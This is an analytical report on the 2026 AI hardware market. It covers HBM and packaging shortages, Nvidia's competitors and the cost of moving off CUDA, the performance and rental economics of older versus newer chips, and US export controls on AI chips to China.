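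Amazon will probably have to compete for the newest memory as well. If Trainium4 has eight memory stacks, each must deliver about 3 terabytes per second. Each of HBM3E's 1,024 data wires would then have to carry about 24 gigabits per second, roughly three times the speed in the B300. HBM4 has 2,048 wires, so each would have to carry about 12, which is ambitious but plausible. Trainium4 therefore almost certainly needs HBM4 or its successor, and Amazon will be buying it in 2027, a year in which memory makers expect severe shortages.

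A chip designer can also avoid competing with Rubin for 3-nanometre wafers. AMD makes the MI455X's main dies on TSMC's 2-nanometre process, and Google apparently does the same for the new TPUs, but Chen reported in September that 2-nanometre wafers were scarce too. Google also splits the design work between Broadcom, for the TPU 8t, and MediaTek, for the TPU 8i, according to NAND Research. Each partner has its own relationship with TSMC, which may help Google get more capacity. Other packaging companies could help most because they would add capacity instead of redistributing what exists, but Intel's packaging orders for Google's and Amazon's chips were still only prospects in the autumn.

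### Chips that keep the model in on-chip memory

Groq's chips, like some others, hold a model's weights on the logic die itself, in a type of memory called SRAM. Each bit of SRAM usually takes six transistors, while a bit of DRAM takes one transistor and a capacitor, so a die has room for very little SRAM. The TPU 8i has more than most, at 384 megabytes, but that is less than a seven-hundredth of its HBM capacity.

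Amazon's Trainium3SR, announced on 1 December 2026, combines SRAM with HBM. An ordinary Trainium3 processes the prompt, and a separate SRAM chip generates the answer, the step where memory speed matters most. Amazon's Ergo model produces 400 tokens per second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 with the SRAM chip, according to *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* (Dotson, 2026). The system is available only as a limited preview, and its Trainium3 part still needs HBM.

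Cerebras, an American chip company, turns an entire wafer into one chip with 44 GB of SRAM. The chip needs no HBM or CoWoS. OpenAI agreed in January 2026 to use 750 megawatts of Cerebras systems through 2028.

These designs need far more silicon to hold a large model. Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights, according to *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026). At half a byte each, they take up 550 GB. Three B300s can hold them, and their six logic dies use about a tenth of a wafer. Cerebras would need 13 wafers, around 130 times as much silicon. It uses TSMC's 5-nanometre process, where wafers are easier to get than at 3 nanometres, but no foundry could make enough wafers to replace most of the world's HBM.

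The extra speed is worth paying for when someone is waiting for an agent to finish a long task, but it costs too much for most other work. Nvidia's Groq-based racks, which it planned to ship first to Nebius, have the same drawback. On the August earnings call, Huang said that these racks produced fewer tokens in total, at a higher cost per token, and that ordinary Vera Rubin racks would fill the vast majority of data centres.

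### Are Nvidia's rivals getting more capacity?

Nvidia's three main rivals, Google, Amazon and AMD, already use a substantial share of the scarce packaging and memory. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* estimates that they used about 29% of CoWoS capacity and 21% of HBM by value in 2025. That was about half as much packaging as Nvidia used, but less than a third as much memory, mainly because many of their chips carried fewer or cheaper HBM stacks.

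According to the supply-chain sources in Chen's September report, Amazon has since been sending more AI chip designs to TSMC for production, and its chip division, Annapurna, has received more 3-nanometre capacity. The sources did not say how much more, but the increase was probably small compared with Nvidia's allocation.

Morgan Stanley forecasts that AMD will gain CoWoS share from Nvidia in 2027, but that gain may not bring a matching increase in AMD's AI chips. Yang attributes the gain to processors for AI agents. These are probably general-purpose server processors, which run the programs and tools that agents use, and they could take up much of AMD's additional packaging.

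AMD is also much smaller than Nvidia. Its data-centre revenue grew by 97% to $8.5 billion in the third quarter, according to *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026), but that is only 8% of Nvidia's and includes server processors. AMD expects its total revenue to grow by more than 80% in 2027, with data centres making up about 80% of the total, up from 64% in the third quarter. If 64% was typical of 2026, data-centre revenue would grow by at least 125%. Nvidia expects its revenue to grow by 75%, so AMD would grow faster, but from a much smaller base.

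AMD has found large buyers. OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD chips over several years, and received the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a nominal price if the two companies meet certain targets. The shares are in effect a discount for OpenAI, whereas Nvidia invests in its customers. Meta signed a similar agreement for 6 gigawatts in February 2026.

### Buying memory directly

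A developer with its own chip has to secure memory for it, and some companies now deal directly with the memory makers. OpenAI's letters of intent with Samsung and SK hynix are the most ambitious example, with a target of 900,000 DRAM wafers a month. SK hynix said this was more than twice the industry's HBM capacity at the time, and analysts put it at around 40% of the world's DRAM output.

OpenAI can't have bought anything close to this so far, since Samsung and SK hynix have promised large parts of their output to other customers. The target makes more sense as an estimate of what OpenAI's data centres might eventually need, including ordinary server memory and the HBM inside chips it buys from other companies. The target also gave memory makers a reason to expand.

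The cloud companies moved quickly to secure memory. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta had offered to buy as much memory as Micron could deliver, at any price. Korean newspapers reported in January 2026 that SK hynix was the only supplier of HBM3E for Microsoft's Maia 200. Chip designers have made similar arrangements. In March, Samsung and AMD signed a memorandum of understanding that would make Samsung the main supplier of HBM4 for AMD's MI455X.

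Such contracts protect a custom chip from being the last to get memory, but the chip also needs packaging. If a cloud company has contracted HBM for a million chips and TSMC can package only 400,000, the company has to store or resell the unused HBM. Under a take-or-pay contract, it must pay for the full amount. Large cloud companies can bear this risk more easily than a start-up can, and they can use ordinary DRAM in millions of other servers.

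### What it costs to leave CUDA

Most AI software runs on CUDA, the platform Nvidia has developed since 2006 for programming its chips. Moving that software to another company's chips takes work at several levels.

| Level | What it does | What changes on another chip |
|---|---|---|
| Framework, such as PyTorch | Lets researchers describe a model in Python | Little, if the chip fully supports the framework |
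| Compiler | Turns the description into instructions for the chip | Unusual models may run slowly or fail |
| Kernels | Carry out the heaviest calculations | Engineers rewrite the important ones |
| Communication library | Moves data between chips | Engineers may have to divide the model differently |
| Operations | Finds faults and restarts failed jobs | Staff need new tools and experience |

PyTorch, which most AI researchers use, now works on all the main chips. Developers previously had to add special commands to their training programs for Trainium, but Trainium now runs standard PyTorch code, according to *Amazon’s Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* (Chen and Patel, 2026).

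Kernels are harder to move to another chip. A kernel splits a large calculation into pieces that fit in the small on-chip memory, and times the work so that new data arrives when the arithmetic units need it. The best way to do this depends on the chip, so kernels need rewriting even for new generations of Nvidia's own chips. FlashAttention-2, a widely used kernel, reached 35% of the H100's peak speed, and researchers raised this to 75% in 2024 by redesigning it for that chip. Google said at the Hot Chips conference that existing programs would run on its new TPUs, but that engineers would get the best performance by writing kernels in Pallas, Google's own language.

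At the largest scale, the network between chips starts to matter as much as the chips. Many models are divided into "experts" and send each token to only a few. The experts sit on different chips, so the chips constantly exchange small pieces of data. In Nvidia's rack, any of the 72 chips can reach any other through a switch. Google's training systems connect up to 9,600 chips, but each chip has direct links only to its neighbours, so data may have to pass through many others. Google's smaller TPU 8i systems use a different network that cuts the longest route from 16 links to 7, as ServeTheHome explains. A developer that moves between these systems has to reconsider which parts of the model go on which chip.

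Developers also design models to suit particular chips. 龙, in *SemiAnalysis创始人：推理或超越石油成全球最大市场，2040年太空数据中心将主导全球算力*, reports that Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, sees this as Nvidia's real protection. DeepSeek chose the size and number of its models' experts to run well on Nvidia's Hopper chips, and Patel says its models run poorly on Google's TPUs, as do open models from Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent. But his own company's tests do not fully support this, since Google's Ironwood TPU did very well on Alibaba's Qwen and on GLM, another open Chinese model. Google's engineers may have closed the gap, or the problem may be mostly with DeepSeek's models.

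Opinions on Trainium's software differ in the same way. In October, Chen and Patel called it "nowhere close to the maturity of the CUDA ecosystem" after finding several bugs. A month later, Chen and colleagues wrote that software was no longer a major challenge. The October article is about training, where researchers constantly try out new model designs. The November one is about running finished models, which is easier to move to another chip because engineers need to make only a few designs work well.

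AI could make switching cheaper. Chen and Patel credit AI coding agents with part of Amazon's rapid progress. Agents are well suited to writing kernels because a computer can check a kernel's correctness and measure its speed. Testing a training run on tens of thousands of chips is harder to automate, because an error may appear only after weeks of expensive work.

Whether a switch pays off depends mostly on scale:

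number of chips needed to break even = cost of switching ÷ saving per chip

Suppose moving to another chip takes 200 engineers a year and costs $100 million. If each chip saves $10,000, the developer breaks even at 10,000 chips. A company with a million chips would save $10 billion, while one with 500 would save $5 million, for a net loss of $95 million. The smaller company will stay with Nvidia unless somebody else has already done the work.

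### Anthropic uses three kinds of chip

Anthropic has spread its work more widely than any other frontier developer. Its main agreements by May 2026 were:

| Supplier | Chips | Announced size |
|---|---|---|
| Google | TPUs | Up to 1 million chips, with over 1 gigawatt due in 2026 |
| Google and Broadcom | Next-generation TPUs | Several gigawatts from 2027 |
| Amazon | Trainium2 to Trainium4 | Up to 5 gigawatts, with nearly 1 due by the end of 2026 |
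| Microsoft | Nvidia | $30 billion of cloud services, up to 1 gigawatt |
| SpaceX | Nvidia | Over 300 megawatts, more than 220,000 chips |

These figures are contract sizes, and part of the capacity does not exist yet. If Google and Amazon deliver on time, Anthropic will end 2026 with roughly 2 gigawatts of chips that Nvidia did not design. It also has some of the first AMD Helios racks.

Anthropic uses TPUs for almost all of its pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, according to Patel. It runs finished models for customers on Trainium2 and Trainium3. These chips also generate the practice answers for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving a score, as Chen and Patel describe. Amazon has built an entire data centre around Trainium for Anthropic, an analyst told TechTarget (*New Google TPUs multiply AI infrastructure efficiency*, 2026).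 The same analyst said in April that TPUs were still mostly for Google's own use.

Buying from several suppliers gives Anthropic more ways to get chips in a shortage. It can also bargain, since each supplier knows that Anthropic can take its next order elsewhere. Patel says that Anthropic's models use a larger share of their weights for each token than OpenAI's do, which suits TPUs. Anthropic seems to have designed its models and chosen its chips together, and a developer with models built for Nvidia's racks could not quickly do the same.

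Running the same model on several platforms can also introduce bugs and make them harder to diagnose. In September 2025 Anthropic described three bugs that had made some of Claude's answers worse for weeks. One was a wrong setting on TPU servers, which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Another was a fault in the TPU compiler that could make the software drop the most likely next token. The symptoms differed between platforms, so Anthropic's engineers took longer to find the causes.

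Using a mix of chips also does not protect Anthropic from a stoppage at TSMC, which would cut off new TPUs, Trainiums and Nvidia chips at the same time. Anthropic also depends heavily on Google and Amazon, which own shares in it but sell competing models. Google needs TPUs for its own Gemini models.

### Nvidia's answer, and its rivals' replies

When an analyst raised OpenAI's and Anthropic's own chips on the August call, Huang replied that many custom chips only run models, and only for one cloud or service. Nvidia's systems handle every stage, from preparing data to running agents, and are available in every cloud. Nvidia also says they run all the leading closed and open models. A buyer can therefore use a rack for training this year and for customers' requests later, or rent it to someone else, which makes lenders more willing to finance it.

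Huang's description fits Microsoft's Maia 200 but not Google's TPUs. Google designed the TPU 8t specifically for training, and Anthropic's pretraining shows that another company can train frontier models on TPUs.

Google's and Amazon's chips are also becoming less tied to their own clouds. Google now puts TPUs in customers' own data centres and has nearly 100 TPU customers, including AI developers, trading firms, retailers and universities (Vahdat, 2026, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*). Shan and colleagues name Oracle, OpenAI and Meta among these customers. Amazon plans to start selling Trainium3 outside its own cloud in 2027. Xie and colleagues think Amazon can easily undercut Nvidia and AMD because both charge such large markups. AMD has always sold its chips to any cloud that wanted them.

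However, Google and Amazon keep buying from Nvidia. Amazon began renting out Vera Rubin systems the same day it announced Trainium3SR, and said customers wanted Nvidia chips in almost every part of its business. Kerravala thinks Nvidia's advantage has always been the systems, software and supply chain around its chips, rather than the chips themselves.

Huang's argument is strongest for smaller developers. A start-up that builds on an open model can usually run it on Nvidia chips the same day and move to another cloud if prices rise. It could rent TPUs or Trainium instead, and Google and Amazon have already done much of the software work for popular open models. If it wants to train an unusual model, it will probably have to wait for Nvidia chips or use older ones.

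## How much does a developer lose by running older hardware?

Most of the Nvidia chips in use in late 2026 are Blackwells and Hoppers, because Vera Rubin has been shipping in volume only since August. That month Nvidia told investors that Vera Rubin delivers 30 times the throughput per megawatt of Grace Blackwell Ultra, the 72-chip rack also called GB300, at one thirty-fifth of the cost per token. Most other measurements show a gap of between 1.4 and about 5 times. How much a developer loses depends a lot on whether it is training a large model, running experiments or serving users.

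### Training one large model

The best public comparison for training comes from MLPerf, a set of benchmarks from the industry consortium MLCommons. Companies run the tests themselves under common rules and choose what to submit, so results from rival chipmakers are only partly comparable, as The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* points out. Comparing two generations of Nvidia's own systems avoids much of this problem.

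In the November round, 1,024 Rubin chips completed the test for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, in 4.14 minutes. The same number of GB300 chips took 8.03 minutes, according to Nvidia (2026). The test covers only a short stretch of training, and a real run takes weeks or months. Rubin's lead was smaller on the other six tests, where it was 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast.

Rubin also costs more to own. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) estimates that a Rubin chip costs its owner $3.57 an hour, including electricity and the data centre, compared with $2.36 for a GB300 chip and $1.84 for one in the older GB200 rack. The last column of the table shows Rubin's speed advantage divided by its extra cost.

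| MLPerf test | Rubin's speed per chip (GB300 = 1) | Rubin's training per dollar (GB300 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion weights | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| gpt-oss, 20 billion weights | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Fine-tuning Llama 2, 70 billion weights | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Reinforcement learning on Qwen 3.5, 397 billion weights | 1.4 | 0.9 |

By this estimate, a developer that owns GB300s pays about 30% more than a Rubin owner to train a very large model, and roughly the same for the smaller jobs. The gap will probably widen, since Nvidia's engineers have already used newer software to cut Rubin's times on three of the tests. The cost estimates also date from July, before Nvidia began production shipments.

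A developer can make up for slower chips by using more of them. The fastest DeepSeek-V3 time in the November round came from 10,240 GB300 chips, which are older than Rubin. In the previous round, 8,192 chips in GB200 racks finished in 2.02 minutes, according to Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks*, about half the time that 1,024 Rubin chips needed. But the GB200 run used eight times as many chips, and at Ibarra and colleagues' hourly costs it would cost about twice as much as the Rubin run. Some of the extra cost comes from coordinating so many chips and from older software.

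Even Hopper chips can probably still train models close to the frontier. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Many took far fewer, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote the same day, in a post that 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second. If a developer gets 40% of that in practice, a run of 10²⁶ operations on 30,000 H100s takes:

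10²⁶ ÷ (30,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 8.3 million seconds, or about 96 days

Anthropic rents more than seven times that many Nvidia chips from SpaceX alone. A developer with only 3,000 H100s would need more than two and a half years to finish, and its methods would be badly out of date by then. For training, newer chips mostly change how much a run costs and how long it takes. Large runs are much more often impractical because a developer has too few chips than because its chips are old.

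### Running many experiments

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, most of it on experiments and unreleased models rather than the final training runs of its released models.

The MLPerf tests on gpt-oss and the small Llama model are the closest public stand-ins for a typical experiment. Suppose a team can run 100 experiments a month on its GB300s. With the same number of Rubins it could run 160, but with the same budget it could run only about 106. In a shortage, a team that can't get more chips therefore loses 60 experiments a month by having the older ones, while a team limited by money loses only about 6.

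Researchers also get results sooner on newer hardware. An experiment that takes 24 hours on GB300s takes 15 on Rubins, which helps when each experiment depends on the result of the one before.

The size of a developer's experiments may matter more than their number. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new training methods help very little in small runs and much more in large ones. In Davidson's example, which uses invented numbers, dividing a model into experts makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A developer that can run only the small test sees a 10% gain and may well drop the idea.

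At the same 40% of peak speed, a test of 10²⁵ operations would take 1,000 H100s about 290 days and 30,000 H100s about 10 days. A developer with little computing power can therefore miss good methods altogether, unless someone else publishes them. Having Rubins instead of GB300s would help, but far less than having 30 times as many chips.

### Serving users, and where the factor of 30 comes from

The claim of 30 times comes from a test in which Vera Rubin served AI coding agents. Nvidia ran the test on AgentX, a SemiAnalysis benchmark that replays recorded coding sessions. It used DeepSeek V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion weights, at 160 tokens per second for each user. Nvidia's technical post gives the result as "up to 30x" and doesn't state the precision (the number of bits per weight). Nvidia's chief financial officer left out "up to" when repeating the figure to investors. The cost claim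 was also "up to" 35 times, IT Brief New Zealand reported.

The two maximums probably come from different response speeds. Ibarra and colleagues found that Rubin's cost advantage is slightly smaller than its advantage per megawatt, because a Rubin system costs more per megawatt. If it produced 30 times as many tokens per megawatt, its cost per token should be a little less than 30 times lower, not 35 times.

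Response speed matters so much because a faster service has to use smaller batches. In one configuration that SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut each chip's output from about 5,900 tokens per second to 200. Every system has a speed beyond which it can serve very few users. If a tester picks a speed close to the older system's limit, the newer one can appear 10 or 30 times better, even if the gap at ordinary speeds is small.

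Ibarra and colleagues compared CoreWeave's measurements of an early Vera Rubin rack, running DeepSeek R1 with 4-bit weights, with their own July 2026 measurements of GB300. Rubin produced about twice as many tokens per megawatt as GB300 at speeds up to 100 tokens per second, and 5.4 times as many at 300 tokens per second, the very end of GB300's range.

| Test | Model | Tokens per second for each user | Rubin's advantage over GB300 |
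|---|---|---|---|
| Ibarra and colleagues | DeepSeek R1, 4-bit | up to 100 | about 2 times per megawatt |
| Ibarra and colleagues | DeepSeek R1, 4-bit | about 200 | about 4 times per megawatt |
| Ibarra and colleagues | DeepSeek R1, 4-bit | 300 | 5.4 times per megawatt |
| MLPerf Endpoints, November | Kimi K3 | at least 50 | 11 times per kilowatt |
| Nvidia, on AgentX | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 160 | up to 30 times per megawatt |

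MLPerf's September results for running models, which Nvidia's benchmark page summarises, put Rubin's throughput at up to 3.7 times GB300's.

The Kimi K3 result is the strongest evidence for a very large gap. Kimi K3 is a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion weights, and the test imitates agents working through long tasks. Nvidia (2026) reports that 32 Rubin chips produced about 410 tokens per second per kilowatt while serving 1,024 requests at once. The 48 GB300 chips produced 37 while serving only 48 requests. Rubin has the same amount of memory as GB300 and reads it 2.8 times as fast, so memory alone can't explain an 11-fold difference. Some of the rest presumably comes from software and from how Nvidia configured the two systems. The Rubin figures are provisional, and a better-tuned GB300 system might narrow the gap.

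DeepSeek R1 is an old model, and Ibarra and colleagues expect Rubin to do better on larger models and longer conversations. A developer that serves a very large model to agents could therefore lose much more than a factor of two by staying on Blackwell. For an ordinary chatbot, the loss seems closer to a factor of two, and the difference in cost is smaller. At speeds up to 100 tokens per second, Ibarra and colleagues found Rubin only about 1.5 times cheaper per token than GB200.

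Software updates also improve older systems after purchase. CoreWeave advertised Rubin as 10 times better than Blackwell per megawatt, but its baseline was GB200 with software from 2025. Nvidia says software advances alone raised performance by up to 1.6 times between the April and September rounds of MLPerf's tests for running models. Rubin's software will improve too, probably faster, because it is newer.

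A newer chip can let a developer offer faster responses than an older one can. In Ibarra and colleagues' tests, GB200 could not exceed 250 tokens per second for each user and GB300 could not exceed 300, while Rubin still worked at 350. But these limits depend partly on software. SemiAnalysis tested TileRT, a program that keeps one continuous process running on the chips instead of launching thousands of small ones. TileRT reached 340 tokens per second with the Chinese model GLM-5.1 on a server of eight Blackwell chips, nearly twice the best previous result from a GB300 rack. The Chinese companies Xiaomi and Z.ai already use it in their products. However, it can serve only one request at a time, so it suits little besides expensive premium services.

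Hopper owners lose the most on very large models. Nvidia puts GB300's advantage over the H200 at up to 15 times per megawatt for DeepSeek V4-Pro and about 80 times for Kimi K3. At 4.25 bits each, Kimi K3's weights take about 1,490 GB. A server with eight H200s holds 1,128 GB, so the developer has to split the model between servers, and the network between them is much slower than the links inside a GB300 rack. The developer could still serve a smaller model from a single H200 server.

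A developer that stays on Hopper also puts off a lot of engineering, because Hopper kernels do not run on Blackwell. Rubin can run Blackwell kernels, so Blackwell users can move to Rubin quickly and tune their software later.

### What rental prices say about older chips

In January 2026, Amazon charged almost $5 an hour for an H200, more than twice what Ibarra and colleagues estimate it costs to own and run a much faster GB300 chip. Hardly anyone would pay much for an H200 if newer chips made all AI work 30 times cheaper. Amazon's price includes its profit and the rest of the machine, and other clouds may charge less, so it is a poor guide to the H200's exact value, but it is good evidence that the chip had not become worthless.

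NAND Research's *MLPerf 6.0 Inference* likewise argues that AI infrastructure loses value more slowly than the release of new chips suggests. Scarcity explains much of this in 2026. When chips are plentiful, a customer will pay for an old chip only in proportion to the work it does:

highest sensible rent for the old chip = rent of the new chip × (old chip's speed ÷ new chip's speed)

If a new chip rents for $10 an hour and is four times as fast as an old one, the old one is worth $2.50 an hour. But in a shortage, a customer that can't get the new chip may pay $5 an hour for the old one, which is twice what a competitor with the new chip pays for the same work. A company that bought its H200s years ago is much better off, because it can use them at their original cost or rent them out at the high price.

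Owners have little reason to switch old chips off. An H200 with its share of the server and cooling uses perhaps 1.5 kilowatts, which costs 15 cents an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Even if the rent fell by 90%, it would still cover the electricity more than three times over. An owner that has run out of power but can get new chips has more reason to replace old ones. At ordinary response speeds, Rubins would produce about twice as many tokens as GB300s from the same electricity, and the advantage over H200s would be much larger. Owners may therefore retire old chips quickly once Nvidia can supply enough new ones to fill every site.

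### Do better algorithms make up for older chips?

AI developers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less computing power. McCandlish attributes a large part of the recent gains in AI capability to better algorithms that used the same computing power or less, according to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also thinks better algorithms have been the main source of the growth in capability in recent years.

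Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the speed of this progress. They combined results from 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on one scale of capability, and then assumed that:

capability = k × ln(training operations) + b

Here k measures how much extra computing power helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family, Meta trained models of different sizes in the same way, so the differences between them should come from computing power alone. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing power needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of:

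e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

Now take a developer with half the leader's computing power. This is roughly the position of a developer that trains a very large model on GB300s while the leader has the same number of Rubins. At a sixfold yearly gain, it will reach the leader's present level in:

12 × ln 2 ÷ ln 6 ≈ 4.6 months

The result depends heavily on the yearly gain, which Ho and colleagues could only place somewhere between 1 and 50 times.

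| Yearly gain from better algorithms | Time for a developer with half the computing power to reach the leader's present level |
|---|---|
| 50 times | 2.1 months |
| 20 times (estimate from Llama 3.1) | 2.8 months |
| 6 times (central estimate) | 4.6 months |
| 4 times (estimate from Llama 2) | 6 months |
| 1 time (no progress) | never |

A developer with half the leader's computing power stays 4.6 months behind if both make equal algorithmic progress. Suppose the leader's computing power is worth 100 units today and the follower's is worth 50. After 4.6 months, the leader's is worth 200 and the follower's is worth 100. After another 4.6 months, they have 400 and 200. The delay and the ratio between them stay the same.

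Ho and colleagues' figures suggest that halving computing power lowers capability by 0.168 × ln 2, or about 0.12 points. They also show the best models improving by 0.55 points a year from algorithms and larger training runs together. If both developers kept up that pace, the follower would stay about two and a half months behind.

To catch up, the follower needs better methods than the leader. Methods twice as efficient would cancel out the leader's advantage. A small developer sometimes finds such methods, and it can copy others from published papers or learn them from people it hires. But Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and a developer with more of it can test more ideas at larger scales. If the leader keeps the results secret, the gap will grow.

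The sixfold estimate may also be too high for smaller developers. Ho and colleagues assumed that better algorithms help equally at every scale, because they didn't have enough data to test this. If Davidson is right that many methods help only in large runs, a developer doing small runs will gain less than sixfold.

### Do developers with better hardware make better models?

Across all the models in Ho and colleagues' data, capability rises steadily with the logarithm of training operations. But newer models usually had better algorithms as well as more computing power, so this trend doesn't isolate the effect of computing power. The Llama families are better evidence because each kept its training method the same. Judging by them, doubling the computing power raises capability by about a fifth of the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. That advantage is useful but not decisive,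 and the estimate comes from a single company's older models.

The newest Nvidia chips are not essential. The ten best models in the 2025 data were within about 0.2 points of each other, or around four months of progress. They included models from OpenAI and xAI, which relied mainly on Nvidia, and from Google, which uses its own TPUs. Anthropic also advanced the frontier in 2026 while pretraining mostly on TPUs. But all four companies have enormous amounts of hardware, so their similar results don't show how a developer with a tenth as much would do.

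Open-weight models, which anyone can download, give a rough idea of the loss, because many of their developers have less hardware than the leading American companies. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best models overall. At the end of 2026 they are still some months behind.

That lag reflects more than hardware. A developer can train its model on the output of a stronger one, which is called distillation. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would too, because they would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. Some developers with little hardware therefore benefit from other companies' hardware, and would probably be further behind without it.

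The comparison also covers only models that the public can use. In December Anthropic disclosed results for three internal models from August, September and November, and 机器之心 reports that the November model was significantly more capable than Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. The best open-weight model must therefore be further behind the best existing model than the comparison shows.

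Other factors make hardware look more important than it is. Companies that can afford the most chips can also afford the best researchers and data. A company with a successful model also finds it easier to raise money to buy chips, so good models lead to more hardware, just as more hardware leads to good models.

No public study separates the effect of having older chips from the effect of having fewer. The training benchmarks suggest that the number of chips usually matters more than their age, since about 2,000 GB300s can do the work of 1,000 Rubins on a very large model. A developer that can get the older chips now may do better than one that waits a year for the newer ones.

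## How far do export controls hold back Chinese developers?

The United States does not let Nvidia sell Blackwell or Rubin chips to Chinese companies. It also restricts exports of the HBM and chipmaking machines that China needs to make substitutes. Chinese developers have kept releasing strong models anyway, using older Nvidia chips, Chinese chips, rented data centres abroad and some smuggled hardware.

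### How the rules developed

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls. Its first rule, in October 2022, covered advanced AI chips, supercomputers and chipmaking tools (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*). Nvidia responded with slightly weaker chips for China. BIS then tightened the limits in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

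| Date | What the United States changed | What Nvidia could sell in China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools | A800 and later H800, with slower links between chips |
| November 2023 | Tightened the chip limits and applied them to Chinese companies' foreign branches | H20, with much slower arithmetic |
| December 2024 | Restricted HBM and more tools | H20 |
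| April 2025 | Required a licence for the H20 | Neither chip without a licence |
| August 2025 | Granted some H20 licences | H20, about $60 million in sales |
| January 2026 | Began judging H200 applications case by case | H200, in small amounts |
| November 2026 | Restricted large-scale rental to Chinese companies abroad | H200, in small amounts |

BIS rates a chip's arithmetic by its total processing performance:

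total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

The main limit that BIS set in 2023 was a score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying a chip's trillions of operations per second by the bit length of those operations. An H200 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores about 16,000. The H20 scores about 2,400, half the limit, which made it a poor chip for training. But it can read 4 terabytes per second from memory, more than the H100, which made it a good chip for running models. The 2023 limits did not restrict memory bandwidth.

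In December 2024 BIS extended its export controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* puts HBM first among eight major changes. According to Wang's *Export Controls and HBM*, the package also covered tools for making and packaging HBM and added more than 140 Chinese chipmakers and toolmakers to the Entity List, which restricts what suppliers may sell them. The rule also applies to Samsung and SK hynix because they use American technology to make their memory.

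### The H20, the H200 and China's own limits

Nvidia earned almost nothing from its H20 licences. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it possible to license the H200, a better chip, for sale to China. It caps a chip's sales to China at half of its sales to American users. The seller must show that Chinese orders won't take foundry capacity from American customers, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

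Nvidia received its first H200 licence in February. The chips must pass through the United States for inspection, which adds a 25% tariff, according to Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*. Nvidia did not yet know whether China would let any in.

China had been discouraging purchases of Nvidia chips for months. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. Reuters reported in November 2025 that new state-funded data centres had to use Chinese chips, and in January 2026 that officials had told customs agents to keep Nvidia's H200 out. China later partly eased these restrictions.

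Licensed sales have so far done little for Chinese developers, partly because of their own government. In August Nvidia said that H200 sales to customers in China had made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the July quarter, or less than $890 million. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is fewer than 30,000 chips, compared with the roughly 700,000 H200s Nvidia reportedly had in stock at the end of 2025. Its November forecast again assumed no sales of AI chips for Chinese data centres, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

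### The rules in force now

The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it (BIS (2026)), which a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen before, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes four main changes:

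- Exporters need a licence to supply AI chips to any data centre, anywhere, that they know will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance.
- They also need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States.
- Foundries and packaging companies have fewer ways to show that a chip from an unapproved designer is not a restricted AI chip. This tightens a presumption that BIS set out in January 2025 in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).
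- BIS formally withdrew most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration had declined to enforce.

The rental threshold is low for a company that wants to train a frontier model:

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H200s

At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, 750 H200s would take more than ten years to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations, though they could still serve a modest number of users. An operator can't avoid the limit by splitting the chips between connected sites, because the rule counts linked data centres together. Operators already above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

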